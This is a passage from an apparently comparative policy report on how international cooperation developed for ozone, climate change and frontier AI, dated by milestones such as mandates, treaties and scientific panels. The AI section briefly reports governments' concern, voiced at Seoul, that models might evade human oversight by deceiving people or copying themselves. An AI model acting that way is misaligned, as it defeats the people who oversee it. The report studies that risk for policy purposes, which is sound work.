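The ban did not cover refrigeration, air conditioning or foam, and it exempted some medical inhalers, aircraft maintenance products and insecticides. Shops could sell their existing stock. EPA (1993) estimated that the ban cut the use of CFCs in American aerosols by about 95 per cent and eliminated nearly half of the country's total consumption. Some of the fall came before the ban began, because many companies had already switched to other propellants.

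Sweden and Norway also banned CFC propellants, and Canada followed in May 1980. The Netherlands only required a label on the can.

These countries wanted others to act too. West Germany invited governments to a conference in Munich on 6–8 December 1978, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1979)242* (1979) reproduces the conference's main recommendation in full. The participants unanimously called for a global reduction in CFC releases as a precaution, and for a "significant reduction" in the next few years compared with 1975, but gave no figure. According to the EPA, Japan and the Soviet Union were invited, but neither is on the Commission's list of participants. The UNEP committee later welcomed the outcome as a decision to cut emissions, although it was only a recommendation.

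The Munich meeting could fairly be treated as the starting point, because governments there called for action against CFCs as well as research. The three-year window would then include the decision to negotiate, made in May 1981. But the World Plan came first and had wider participation, including the Soviet Union's.

### The European Community's decision

The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had nine member states in 1980, including several of the largest CFC producers. In May 1978 its ministers had asked members to prevent any increase in CFC production capacity. After Munich, West Germany wanted to go further and cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by 30 per cent from 1975 levels before 1 January 1981. The Commission's draft allowed an extra year and measured the cut from 1976 levels.

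Ministers agreed the measure on 17 December 1979. It became law as the Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 26 March 1980 concerning chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1980). Member states had to ensure that their industries did not increase capacity to make the two main CFCs, F-11 and F-12, and had to cut the use of these chemicals in filling aerosol cans by at least 30 per cent by the end of 1981.

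Neither duty was demanding. A ceiling on capacity lets production rise while factories have spare capacity. Government replies in UNEP's *A Review of Government Responses to Governing Council Decision 8/7B and 9/13B* (1982) show that the aerosol target was easy to meet. Denmark had met it before the Council adopted it, by cutting aerosol use from 1,824 tonnes in 1976 to 952 tonnes in 1979. But Danish foam makers used more CFCs over the same years, and the country's total use fell by only about 8 per cent.

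The Council also weakened the checks on compliance. The Commission's draft required states to supply data so that the Commission could verify whether each had made the cut. The adopted text mentions only the results of studies and research, subject to commercial confidentiality. A British minister told Parliament in December 1979 that the Community had no other plans to reduce CFCs, though it would keep the matter under review (Hansard, 1979).

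This was still binding law for nine countries, and the closest thing to an international limit on CFCs in the period. Like the EU's AI Act, it is left unmarked in the profile because it was the law of one bloc. It also came seventeen days after the third anniversary of the Washington meeting.

### No treaty talks by 1980

By the end of the period, no government body had decided to negotiate a treaty. The next two meetings, both in April 1980, came close to that decision but ended without it.

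At the first meeting, in Oslo, the United States announced that it would propose limiting its CFC production to the 1979 level. Blum (1980), the EPA's deputy administrator, said in *Statement at International Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons* that the other participants agreed to work toward comparable goals "through whatever means are available". The Norwegian hosts had gathered mostly sympathetic governments, and the European Commission also attended. According to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), they decided to press for negotiations on a convention.

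At the second, on 29 April, UNEP's Governing Council adopted decision 8/7B (text circulated later in UNEP 1981). The Council recommended significant cuts in the use of F-11 and F-12 and no increase in capacity, much as the Europeans had just agreed, and invited Tolba to "consider ways of accelerating international co-operation". The invitation mentioned no treaty and nobody to write one, so it was not a negotiating mandate.

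UNEP asked governments for their views that July. Many called for more research, and several favoured a convention. Some misunderstood the question and replied that since they did not use CFCs, "their ozone layer" was safe and the problem belonged to the countries that did.

### From a mandate to Vienna

The scientific case for a treaty weakened before governments agreed to negotiate one. In November 1980 the Coordinating Committee met at Bilthoven in the Netherlands and reduced its estimate of eventual ozone loss from 15 per cent to about 10, because chemists had corrected the rates of several reactions. UNEP's *Report of the Fourth Session* (1980) records that members found no overall change in ozone greater than 2 per cent between 1958 and 1979, and that their confidence in the models ranged from high to very limited. The European Community's representative asked colleagues to confine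 discussion of decision 8/7B to scientific matters.

The Dutch environment minister, Ginjaar, told the same meeting that it was unrealistic to expect indisputable proof soon. He said scientists should assess the risk, and that the issue could be a test case for global environmental policy. His view prevailed, at least on opening talks. On 26 May 1981, UNEP's Governing Council adopted decision 9/13B, which meets the test for a negotiating mandate. In the text circulated by UNEP, the Council decided to start work on a "global framework convention" and set up a group of legal and technical experts to do it. By then, four years and two months after the Washington meeting, the estimate of the damage had fallen by a third since the end of the window.

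The group first met in Stockholm on 20–29 January 1982. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1982)307* (1982) explains that the Community's members had authorised the Commission to negotiate for them. The main Western producers were therefore involved from the start, but their governments could not agree on controls. Canada, the Nordic countries and the United States, which became known as the Toronto Group, wanted others to restrict aerosols, as most of them had already done. The Community preferred a ceiling on production capacity, which it already had, so each side was proposing a rule that would require little change at home and more from its rivals.

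In the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, adopted on 22 March 1985, governments settled for a framework. It committed its parties to cooperate in research, monitoring and exchanging information, and to work together on measures to reduce emissions of harmful substances. But it did not require any party to reduce its production or use of CFCs, or even to stop increasing them. *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, from the Canadian environmental institute IISD, reports that the absence of controls disappointed many people.

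The Vienna treaty set no limits, but the Toronto Group secured a separate resolution calling for negotiations on a protocol that would set some. Governments approved the resolution at the same conference.

### The Montreal Protocol

UNEP organised workshops before the formal talks so that governments could compare forecasts of production and the likely effects of controls without committing themselves. For the first time, industry representatives did more than observe. A workshop paper that UNEP circulated described the problem as weighing real benefits against "theoretical but serious penalties".

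Formal negotiations opened in Geneva in late 1986, where the United States urged freezing and eventually eliminating CFC production, according to a newsletter by Montague. A draft report from the talks, kept by UNEP, records one delegate's proposal for staged reductions of up to 95 per cent with regular reviews. He argued that this would give the world a margin of safety while research continued. Tolba met difficult delegations in private and made proposals based on what he learned.

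About two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force in January 1989. According to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993), the original limits required parties to cut production and imports of certain CFCs to half their 1986 levels by 1998. Parties also had to freeze production of halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, at 1986 levels in 1992. Developing countries had more time.

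Parties also had to restrict trade with non-parties in the controlled chemicals and some related products. A country that refused to join could therefore lose suppliers and customers, and it would lose more of them as more countries joined. In an interview published by ADST, an American diplomatic history association, one negotiator recalls being responsible for the articles on controls, developing countries and trade with non-parties.

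The limits in the protocol were a first instalment. Parties must review them at least every four years, after panels of experts have reported on the science and the available technology. They used these reviews to tighten the treaty repeatedly:

- *London, June 1990*: parties agree to meet the extra costs of compliance in developing countries, which helps to bring in China and India.
- *Copenhagen, 1992*: they bring the end of CFCs forward to 1996 and set a date of 2030 for HCFCs, the less harmful substitutes, as described by Miro and Cox, in *Montreal Protocol revised in Copenhagen*.
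- *Kigali, 2016*: in the fifth amendment, they extend the treaty to HFCs, substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate.

Verification came later than the limits. Parties had to report their figures every year from the start, but took several years to agree on a procedure for dealing with states that broke the rules. Under that procedure, a committee of ten parties examines the reported data and can name a country that does not comply. The committee's checks are imperfect. In 2018 scientists reported rising emissions of F-11, which the protocol had banned since 2010, and an environmental group traced them to illegal production in China.

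### What the ozone hole changed

In the popular account, scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer and governments quickly banned the chemicals that caused it. The Stimson Center's chronology begins in 1977, but the Center introduces the Montreal Protocol as the world's response to a problem discovered in 1985. IISD writes more cautiously that the discovery "spurred on" the negotiators.

In May 1985 a British Antarctic Survey team reported the ozone hole, a sharp fall in ozone over Antarctica each spring that was far larger than anything in the models. Governments had adopted the Vienna Convention about eight weeks earlier and had already resolved to negotiate a protocol, so the discovery cannot have started those negotiations. UNEP's Governing Council adopted its own decision on the next steps on 24 May, as UNEP's *Report of the Steering Committee Meeting* (1985) records, but it was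 carrying out a plan made in Vienna.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, thinks the ozone hole had limited influence on the talks. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Benedick (2005) said that most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly during the talks, because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. The models predicted no global ozone loss at existing emission levels for at least twenty years. The few available measurements of ultraviolet light at ground level showed a decrease. In his account, governments accepted strong controls as a precaution, without proof of damage.

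Benedick has an obvious interest in this version, because it credits diplomats with foresight rather than a reaction to a scare. The argument is also incomplete, because delegates could have been alarmed by the hole without believing that CFCs had caused it, and satellite pictures of it were widely available while they negotiated. Governments that could not agree on any limit in March 1985 agreed to halve production thirty months later. The hole was the most dramatic new fact in between, though some manufacturers had also dropped their opposition and begun looking for substitutes.

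How governments acted once they had proof is a better test. Benedick dates the proof of CFCs' role in the ozone hole to March 1988, six months after the Montreal Protocol, and says that governments then moved rapidly to strengthen the treaty. Within five years they had replaced its target, a 50 per cent cut by 1998, with a ban. The original target would have been strangely mild if they had already been convinced in 1987.

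The hole's main effect was therefore to tighten the protocol. It may also have made the original deal easier to reach, but the evidence is circumstantial. Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress on AI only after a crisis, and the ozone case partly supports them. A shock did speed up agreement, but governments had already spent eight years building a joint scientific committee, adopting national controls and negotiating a convention. Little in the case suggests that the same shock in 1977 would have produced the same treaty.

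### The profile after three years

| Milestone | Position in March 1980 | When states reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint declaration | Reached, in weak form | March 1977 |
| Standing body | Reached | May 1977 |
| Shared scientific assessment | Reached | By the end of 1978 |
| Negotiating mandate | Not reached | May 1981 |
| Binding framework | Not reached | March 1985 |
| Binding limits | Not reached | September 1987 |
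| Working verification | Not reached | 1990 at the earliest |

The ozone assessment is a stronger entry than its nuclear counterpart because the ozone committee estimated the danger and revised the estimate every year, whereas the scientific committee of 1946 dealt mainly with whether control was technically possible. 1978 is the date of the earlier assessment that the ozone committee updated in Paris.

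None of the three achievements counts as inherited, although the standing body nearly does. UNEP's Governing Council had asked for a coordinating mechanism in 1976, but it decided to create this committee only after the Washington meeting. Most of the states that controlled the technology took part from early on. The Soviet Union and Japan sat on the scientific committee but were absent from the Munich conference, where governments discussed cuts.

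The profile leaves out the national aerosol bans, which did more for the ozone layer in these three years than anything on the list. The American ban partly predates this period, since the agencies had proposed it five months before the World Plan. But it was in force by the end of the period and had removed nearly half of CFC consumption in the United States, the largest user.

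## Climate change from 1988 to 1991, and the convention of 1992

Carbon dioxide, methane and several other gases let sunlight through but trap part of the heat that rises from the ground. Burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide to the air, and by the early 1960s measurements at Mauna Loa in Hawaii had shown that its concentration was increasing. Scientists held large international meetings on the likely warming in 1979 and 1985, but governments did not take up the subject seriously until 1988. By then the ozone hole had made it clear that industry could alter the atmosphere on a large scale, and in the summer of that year North America had a severe heat wave and drought.

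### Toronto and Malta

In June 1988 Canada invited more than 300 scientists, officials and politicians from 46 countries to a conference in Toronto. The closing statement of the World Conference on the Changing Atmosphere (1988) described pollution of the air as an uncontrolled experiment whose consequences "could be second only to a global nuclear war". The participants called on governments to:

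- cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 20 per cent from 1988 levels by 2005, with half the cut coming from energy efficiency and half from changes in energy supply
- negotiate a framework convention to protect the atmosphere
- set up a World Atmosphere Fund, financed partly by a levy on fossil fuels in industrialised countries.

The prime ministers of Canada and Norway attended, but the participants did not commit their governments to anything, so the statement cannot serve as the starting document. The 20 per cent target also had a weak basis. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) traces it to a small group of energy experts at the conference. According to the statement itself, stabilising the concentration of carbon dioxide would require a cut of more than 50 per cent.

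That autumn, Malta proposed a United Nations agenda item on the climate as part of the "common heritage of mankind", a phrase from the law of the sea that implies common ownership. The final text instead calls climate change a "common concern", which gives every country an interest in the problem without implying ownership. The General Assembly adopted the text as resolution 43/53 on 6 December 1988 without a vote, according to its voting record, and no large emitter had objected.

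The UN General Assembly resolution *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1988) warned that the effects of warming could be disastrous if governments did not act in time, but its practical instructions were modest. It endorsed a new scientific panel and asked for a review of the science, the likely impacts, possible responses and existing law. Governments had not yet decided that there would be a climate convention, but the review was also to cover "elements for inclusion in a possible future international convention on climate".

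### A scientific panel made up of governments

The new panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), owes its unusual design largely to a disagreement inside the American government. After the Vienna Convention on ozone, Mostafa Tolba of UNEP wanted to repeat the success with climate and wrote to the American secretary of state, George Shultz, urging the United States to act. American agencies could not agree on a reply. In 1983 the EPA had published an assessment that described potentially catastrophic warming, while the National Research Council had stressed the uncertainties and advised waiting. The Department of Energy rejected the conclusions of the 1985 expert meeting because government officials had not prepared them.

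The agencies compromised by recommending an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. According to Agrawala, the United States then strongly influenced the 1987 resolution in which the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) requested such a body. UNEP agreed to help set it up. In June 1988 the leaders of the G7 encouraged the plan, a week before the Toronto conference, and the panel first met in Geneva that November.

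A smaller expert body, an advisory group on greenhouse gases, already existed. UNEP, the WMO and the International Council of Scientific Unions had each nominated two members to it in July 1986. One of the six, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, later recalled that the group had "no money and no muscle". According to Skodvin's *Origin and Design*, a close observer compared the members to private consultants. Bolin, who became the IPCC's first chairman, thought a larger body was necessary because many developing countries did not trust assessments made without their own scientists and policymakers.

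The members of the IPCC are therefore states. Their representatives agree on the scope of each assessment and elect its scientific leaders, as the InterAcademy Partnership's *Climate Change Assessments* explains. Scientists write the long chapters, then go through the short summary with government representatives, who must approve its wording before the panel publishes it. The process is slow, but a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of foreign scientists.

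The design also gave governments more control, which was probably part of its appeal to the US government. The panel had three working groups, on science, impacts and responses, and an American chaired the third. Skodvin cites research suggesting that the United States used this position to show that its domestic policies were effective and that further action was not urgent. She also thinks the third group may have protected the scientists in the other two from political pressure, because it gave governments a place to argue about policy when they had no other.

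Scholars still disagree about the design. Hughes reports that the political scientist Peter Haas has criticised it for stifling the experts. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the later treaty talks, believed it had educated many officials about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate. His view deserves some weight because he had to work with those officials, but it does not rebut the complaint that governments can soften the findings.

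The IPCC completed its first assessment in August 1990, less than two years after it first met. The scientists were certain that human activity was increasing the concentration of greenhouse gases. They expected the world to warm by about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued on their existing path. They were much less sure that human activity had already begun to warm the world, and thought it would take at least another decade to detect the effect unequivocally. Brazil insisted on a disclaimer that the report contained the technical assessment of experts and did not represent government positions.

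### The argument over targets

Some leaders wanted much more than a scientific panel. In March 1989 seventeen heads of state met in The Hague and called for a new institution to combat global warming, with the power to make decisions without unanimous agreement, but governments never created it.

Governments began to argue about how to limit emissions at the first high-level intergovernmental meeting on climate change, held in the Dutch town of Noordwijk on 6 and 7 November 1989. Most European countries wanted "targets and timetables", meaning a numerical limit on each country's emissions and a date for meeting it, as they had used for acid rain and ozone. Canada, Australia and New Zealand partly supported them. The United States was firmly opposed, and Japan and the Soviet Union sided with it less consistently. American officials argued that targets were too rigid, ignored differences between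 countries and would be largely symbolic. They preferred more research and national programmes.

The ministers dealt with the disagreement through careful wording. In the Ministerial Conference on Atmospheric Pollution and Climate Change's *Noordwijk Declaration on Atmospheric Pollution and Climate Change* (1989), industrialised countries agreed to stabilise their emissions "as soon as possible", at levels still to be considered. The declaration gives 2000 as the latest date for stabilising carbon dioxide emissions, but only as the view of "many industrialized nations". The United States could accept this sentence without sharing that view.

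Domestic politics explains more of the American opposition than cost does. The United States did have large reserves of cheap coal, whereas Germany subsidised its coal and could save money by switching to gas. But stabilising emissions would have been easier for the United States than for Japan or Norway, and Norway took the opposite position. Shortly before Noordwijk, White House economic and energy officials took control of the issue from the head of the EPA, William Reilly, who reportedly favoured targets. In Canada, the Netherlands and Germany, environment and foreign ministries kept control for longer.

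A second division, between rich and poor countries, appeared in November 1990 at the Second World Climate Conference in Geneva. Developing countries had just won a special fund to help them carry out the Montreal Protocol, and they wanted governments to treat climate change as a question of development as well as the environment. They agreed on the need for money and technology but on little else. Small island states, which feared rising seas, formed an alliance to press for emission cuts. Oil producers questioned the science and wanted to go slowly. Brazil, India and China insisted on their right to develop and argued that the countries that had caused the problem should solve it.

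The ministers in Geneva again avoided deciding on targets. They said that developed countries should establish emission targets, national programmes, or both, which allowed the United States to keep its position.

### A committee with a deadline

On 21 December 1990 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 45/212, again without a vote. The resolution created the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee to prepare "an effective framework convention on climate change", according to the United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*. This meets the test for a negotiating mandate. Governments wanted the text ready for signature at the UN Conference on Environment and Development, a summit planned for Rio de Janeiro in June 1992.

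Developing countries had succeeded in placing the negotiations under the UN General Assembly, where they had a large majority. Rich countries would have preferred the IPCC, UNEP or the WMO, but developing countries had found it hard to participate equally in the IPCC's technical work.

Governments had also settled on a framework convention, modelled on the Vienna Convention. Canada had initially favoured a general law of the atmosphere, covering acid rain, ozone and climate together, on the model of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention. Most governments preferred the smaller task because the sea negotiations had been long and unwieldy.

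The committee met in Washington in February 1991, Geneva in June and Nairobi in September. Delegates spent much of these sessions on procedure and repeating their positions, but they also learned which of the other side's demands were firm. The three-year window ended on 6 December with no agreed text. The fourth session opened in Geneva three days later, and on 19 December the UN General Assembly urged the committee to finish in time for Rio.

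The main positions were as follows:

| Group | Emission targets | Money | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Community | Binding targets and dates for industrialised countries | Use the existing Global Environment Facility | Detailed reports and a procedure for non-compliance |
| United States | No targets or dates | Use the existing facility | Detailed reports and a procedure for non-compliance |
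| Small island states | Early cuts by industrialised countries | A new fund | Less important to them than cuts |
| India, China and many other developing countries | Acceptable if they applied only to industrialised countries | A new fund, with money beyond existing aid | Weak, to protect their sovereignty |
| Oil producers | None | Secondary to preventing controls | Preferably no convention at all |

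The Global Environment Facility was a joint project of the World Bank and two UN agencies, so rich countries had more influence over it than they would have had over a fund run by the General Assembly. The United States wanted stronger reporting and supervision under the treaty than most developing countries did, but it opposed the limits that such supervision might have enforced.

### The bargain of May 1992

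Real bargaining began only in the last months before Rio. The committee worked by consensus, which gave a country as important as the United States something close to a veto. The Rio deadline pushed governments to agree, because few wanted to arrive at such a public summit without a treaty. Before the final session in New York, Ripert prepared a compromise text that removed many of the competing versions. A small group of delegations settled the remaining points in late-night meetings, and the committee adopted the convention on 9 May 1992, five months after the window closed.

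The central compromise is in Article 4. In one passage, industrialised countries recognise that a return to "earlier levels" of emissions by the end of the decade would help, and in another they accept the aim of returning to 1990 levels, but without a date. Supporters of targets could read the two passages together as a promise to return to 1990 levels by 2000, while the United States could read them separately and deny having made that promise. A country whose emissions were still above 1990 levels in 2000 would not clearly have broken the treaty, so Article 4 fails the test for a binding limit.

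The other parts of the bargain were more concrete:

- *All parties* must compile inventories of their emissions, develop national programmes and report on what they are doing.
- *Industrialised countries* must report in more detail, with estimates of how far their policies will reduce emissions.
- *The richest countries* must pay for developing countries' reports and for the extra cost of measures that both sides agree on.
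- *Developing countries* accept no emission target, under the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which the parties recorded in the preamble.

Developing countries wanted a separate fund, but the parties made the Global Environment Facility the temporary channel for the money and left several other disputes to their first meeting. They also agreed on a long-term objective of stabilising greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that would prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but did not specify the level.

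In return for these concessions, almost every country joined. By the end of the Rio summit, 154 states and the European Community had signed. The convention entered into force on 21 March 1994, after fifty ratifications, and IIED's *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC* later counted 197 parties. The United Nations describes an enormous effort by more than 140 states to produce the convention in less than seventeen months, which was quick for an environmental treaty.

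Opinions on the bargain depended on what people thought a treaty was for. Many environmental groups wanted specific obligations and sanctions for breaking them. Geoffrey Palmer, a former prime minister of New Zealand, proposed compulsory settlement of disputes and an international body whose rules would bind even states that disagreed. Defenders of a softer approach thought regular meetings, shared science and national reports would gradually make stronger commitments possible. They could cite the quick move from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol on ozone.

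The softer approach was probably the only one available in 1992, because the United States would not have joined a treaty with binding targets and Palmer's plan required all governments to give up more sovereignty than most would accept. ADST's *Negotiating the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (2015) reports that people saw the convention as an important first step, even though it lacked national limits and enforcement. Whether it was a good bargain depended on what governments agreed to next.

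### Kyoto and Paris

The negotiators tried not to lose time while parliaments ratified the convention. Participants at a meeting in Bellagio, Italy, in January 1992 already expected ratification to take months and probably years. *A Prompt Start* (Chayes, Skolnikoff and Victor, 1992), the report on that meeting, recommended getting some of the institutions working immediately. The negotiating committee met six more times before the parties held their first conference, in Berlin in 1995.

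In Berlin the parties agreed to negotiate stronger commitments, but only for industrialised countries. The result was the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, in which industrialised countries undertook to reduce their emissions of carbon dioxide and five other gases, each with its own fully binding numerical target. *The International Climate Change Regime* (Bodansky, 2005) describes the protocol as a supplement to the convention, which is the "constitution" of the climate regime.

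The Kyoto Protocol did not enter into force until February 2005, and it did not limit the two largest emitters. The United States had signed but never ratified it, and China, which had ratified it, had no target because it was a developing country. The protocol limited the emissions of the European Union, Japan and Russia, although Russia's emissions had fallen so far after the collapse of Soviet industry that its limit required no new effort.

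The Paris Agreement of December 2015 instead requires every party, including China, to submit a national target, report on its progress and submit a new target every five years. Each government chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. This made wide participation easier, but the United States, a large emitter, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

IISD's *Global Climate Change Governance* identifies two continuing problems: how to divide responsibility between countries, and how to make an agreement effective while keeping the largest emitters in it. The negotiators of 1992 had postponed both. Governments agreed to binding emissions limits in Kyoto, but the United States did not ratify the agreement. In Paris they got nearly every country to join by giving up binding limits. The quick start produced lasting institutions and a steady supply of information,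 but not an agreement that bound the United States and China to specific cuts.

### The profile after three years

| Milestone | Position on 6 December 1991 | When states reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint declaration | Reached | 6 December 1988 |
| Standing body | Reached, inherited | November 1988 |
| Shared scientific assessment | Reached, inherited | August 1990 |
| Negotiating mandate | Reached | 21 December 1990 |
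| Binding framework | Not reached | 9 May 1992 |
| Binding limits | Not reached | December 1997 |
| Working verification | Not reached | 1994 at the earliest |

The IPCC predates resolution 43/53, so the standing body is clearly inherited. The scientific assessment is a closer case, because governments used the resolution to widen the panel's task to include existing law and a possible convention. But they also thanked the panel for work "already initiated", so the assessment counts as inherited too.

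This report dates the mandate to December 1990, though an earlier date is possible. According to the Noordwijk declaration, the governing bodies of UNEP and the WMO asked their executive heads in 1989 to begin preparing for negotiations on a framework convention. But they wanted the negotiations to wait for the IPCC's report, and nobody had yet been asked to draft a treaty. The mandate is the most important achievement made entirely within these three years.

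The date given for verification is generous, because the outside experts who began to review industrialised countries' reports in the mid-1990s had no binding limits to check them against. The largest emitters all took part from the beginning. The United States attended throughout and helped to design the IPCC, but it blocked the emission targets that most other industrialised countries were prepared to accept.

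## AI from November 2023 to November 2026

AI diplomacy began at Bletchley Park with a stronger warning than climate diplomacy had, but a less definite plan. Governments agreed to support a joint scientific report and to meet again, and left each country to make its own policy. Climate negotiators, two years after their starting date, had a mandate to write a treaty and a deadline for finishing it.

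### The summit declarations

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments focused on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best of the day. They worried about deliberate misuse, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about losing control of systems that do not do what people intend. They called many of the risks "inherently international in nature". They resolved to study the risks together and to develop their own policies, which they recognised might differ, but no country promised to do anything specific by a particular date.

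In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union were more specific. They described two capabilities that could pose severe risks. A model might give real help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself. The ministers agreed to work with companies on thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model would be too dangerous without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement. The agreement to work on thresholds is the closest the summits have come to a limit.

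The French hosts of the February 2025 summit in Paris shifted the focus to access, jobs and energy use. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that dealt mostly with these subjects and set no thresholds. The United States and Britain declined to sign. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

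India hosted the next summit in February 2026. Nearly ninety countries and organisations endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, including Britain, China and, once again, the United States. It is voluntary and mainly about spreading the benefits of AI. Since then, twenty countries and the EU have issued the call for human control described earlier, but neither of the leading AI powers has joined them.

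| Text | Date | Supporters | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | About sixty countries | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | Nearly ninety countries and organisations | Signed | Signed |
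| Call for human control of AI | Autumn 2026 | 20 countries and the EU | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Support for the summit texts grew as they became vaguer about danger. The two powers have jointly signed only the first text, which named the danger but committed its signatories to little, and the New Delhi text, which was mostly about other things. The summits also depend on countries volunteering to host them. Switzerland has offered to host the next one, in 2027, but no country is obliged to host after that, so the series does not meet the test for a standing body.

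### At the General Assembly, and on military AI

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States sponsored resolution 78/265, adopted on 21 March, in which states called for safe, secure and trustworthy AI and urged one another to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law. China sponsored resolution 78/311, adopted on 1 July, which is about helping poorer countries build their own AI expertise and equipment. Neither country blocked the other's resolution. States did not single out the most capable systems as a danger in either text, so the resolutions broadened the record but added little to what governments had said at Bletchley.

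On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. This policy statement came with no means of verification, and it covers a single decision that neither government had any obvious wish to hand to a machine. Even so, it was the first time the two leaders had jointly ruled out a use of AI.

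Wider efforts on military AI have gone less well. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of principles for responsible military use, and neither the United States nor China was among them. (Talks on autonomous weapons are a separate and older negotiation.)

### The safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two at the time of the Bletchley summit, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea soon had their own. At the Seoul summit, a group of governments declared that they intended to connect these bodies, and in November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The United States was its first chair, and China is not a member. The members have run joint tests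 on models so that their evaluators can compare methods, which is useful groundwork for any future inspection system.

Governments then began to drop the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December the network's members also changed its name, replacing "safety" with "measurement, evaluation and science". Testing continued under the new names, although American interest had moved towards security and competition.

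The network could count as a standing body, since it has members, a continuing task and regular work. But it is an informal arrangement between agencies, and any government can quietly stop taking part, so the UN panel described below is a safer choice for the profile. Using the network instead would make the date nine months earlier, November 2024 rather than August 2025.

### A scientific report in six months

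At the Bletchley summit, the participating countries agreed to support a joint report on the science of frontier AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated experts to an advisory panel, as did the EU and the UN. The interim version appeared on 17 May 2024, a little over six months after the summit.

The interim International AI Safety Report found that developers still understood little about how their own models worked, and that methods for assessing the risks had serious limits. It also recorded disagreement among its contributors, particularly over how likely people were to lose control of an AI system. The first full edition, published in January 2025, sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. A second edition followed in February 2026.

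The International AI Safety Report meets the test for a shared scientific assessment, counting from its interim version of May 2024. Its weakness is political, because governments have not approved its text as they do the IPCC's summaries, and the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back the second.

### The UN panel and the vote on its members

The other scientific body is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments committed to creating the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and others. They settled the details in resolution 79/325, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The panel has forty members, who serve three-year terms, with no more than two from any one country. It must report every year, and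 its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The panel and the Dialogue cover only civilian AI.

The consensus had ended by September 2025, when American officials told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. An American delegate argued that the panel went well beyond the UN's mandate. China and most of America's allies voted in favour.

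The vote did not remove the two American scientists from the panel. They and the two Chinese members were free to take part whatever their governments thought. The panel therefore counts in the profile as a standing body that one controlling state allowed to be created and then opposed, which is unusual. The Soviet Union, by comparison, disliked the atomic energy commission's direction but kept its seat and argued its case there.

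The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, shortly before the first Global Dialogue. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, summarises the report's main warning that solid evidence about AI may arrive too late for useful action. The Dutch environment minister made a similar point about ozone in 1980, which governments eventually accepted, but there is little sign so far that they have accepted it about AI.

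### What came out of Geneva

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, alongside the AI for Good summit, an annual event run by the UN's telecommunications agency, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Under resolution 79/325, each meeting produces a summary by its co-chairs rather than a text negotiated by governments. Giulio Coppi of the campaign group Access Now, a participant quoted by Stokel-Walker, thought that people at the Dialogue had at least warned about humanitarian risks, and that those at the summit had spent the week listening to industry.

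Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, said that agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, told a panel that binding global rules were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. He expected countries to apply their own frameworks beyond their borders and companies to apply their own policies to users everywhere.

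After the Dialogue, the UN launched an AI for Good Global Commission to widen access to AI and build trust. Its more than forty members include heads of state, UN leaders and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese firm ZTE. The American and Chinese governments are not members. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics and others signed an open letter objecting that civil society and academics had no seats. The commission cannot make rules, and because it focuses mainly on access, it does not address the danger named at Bletchley.

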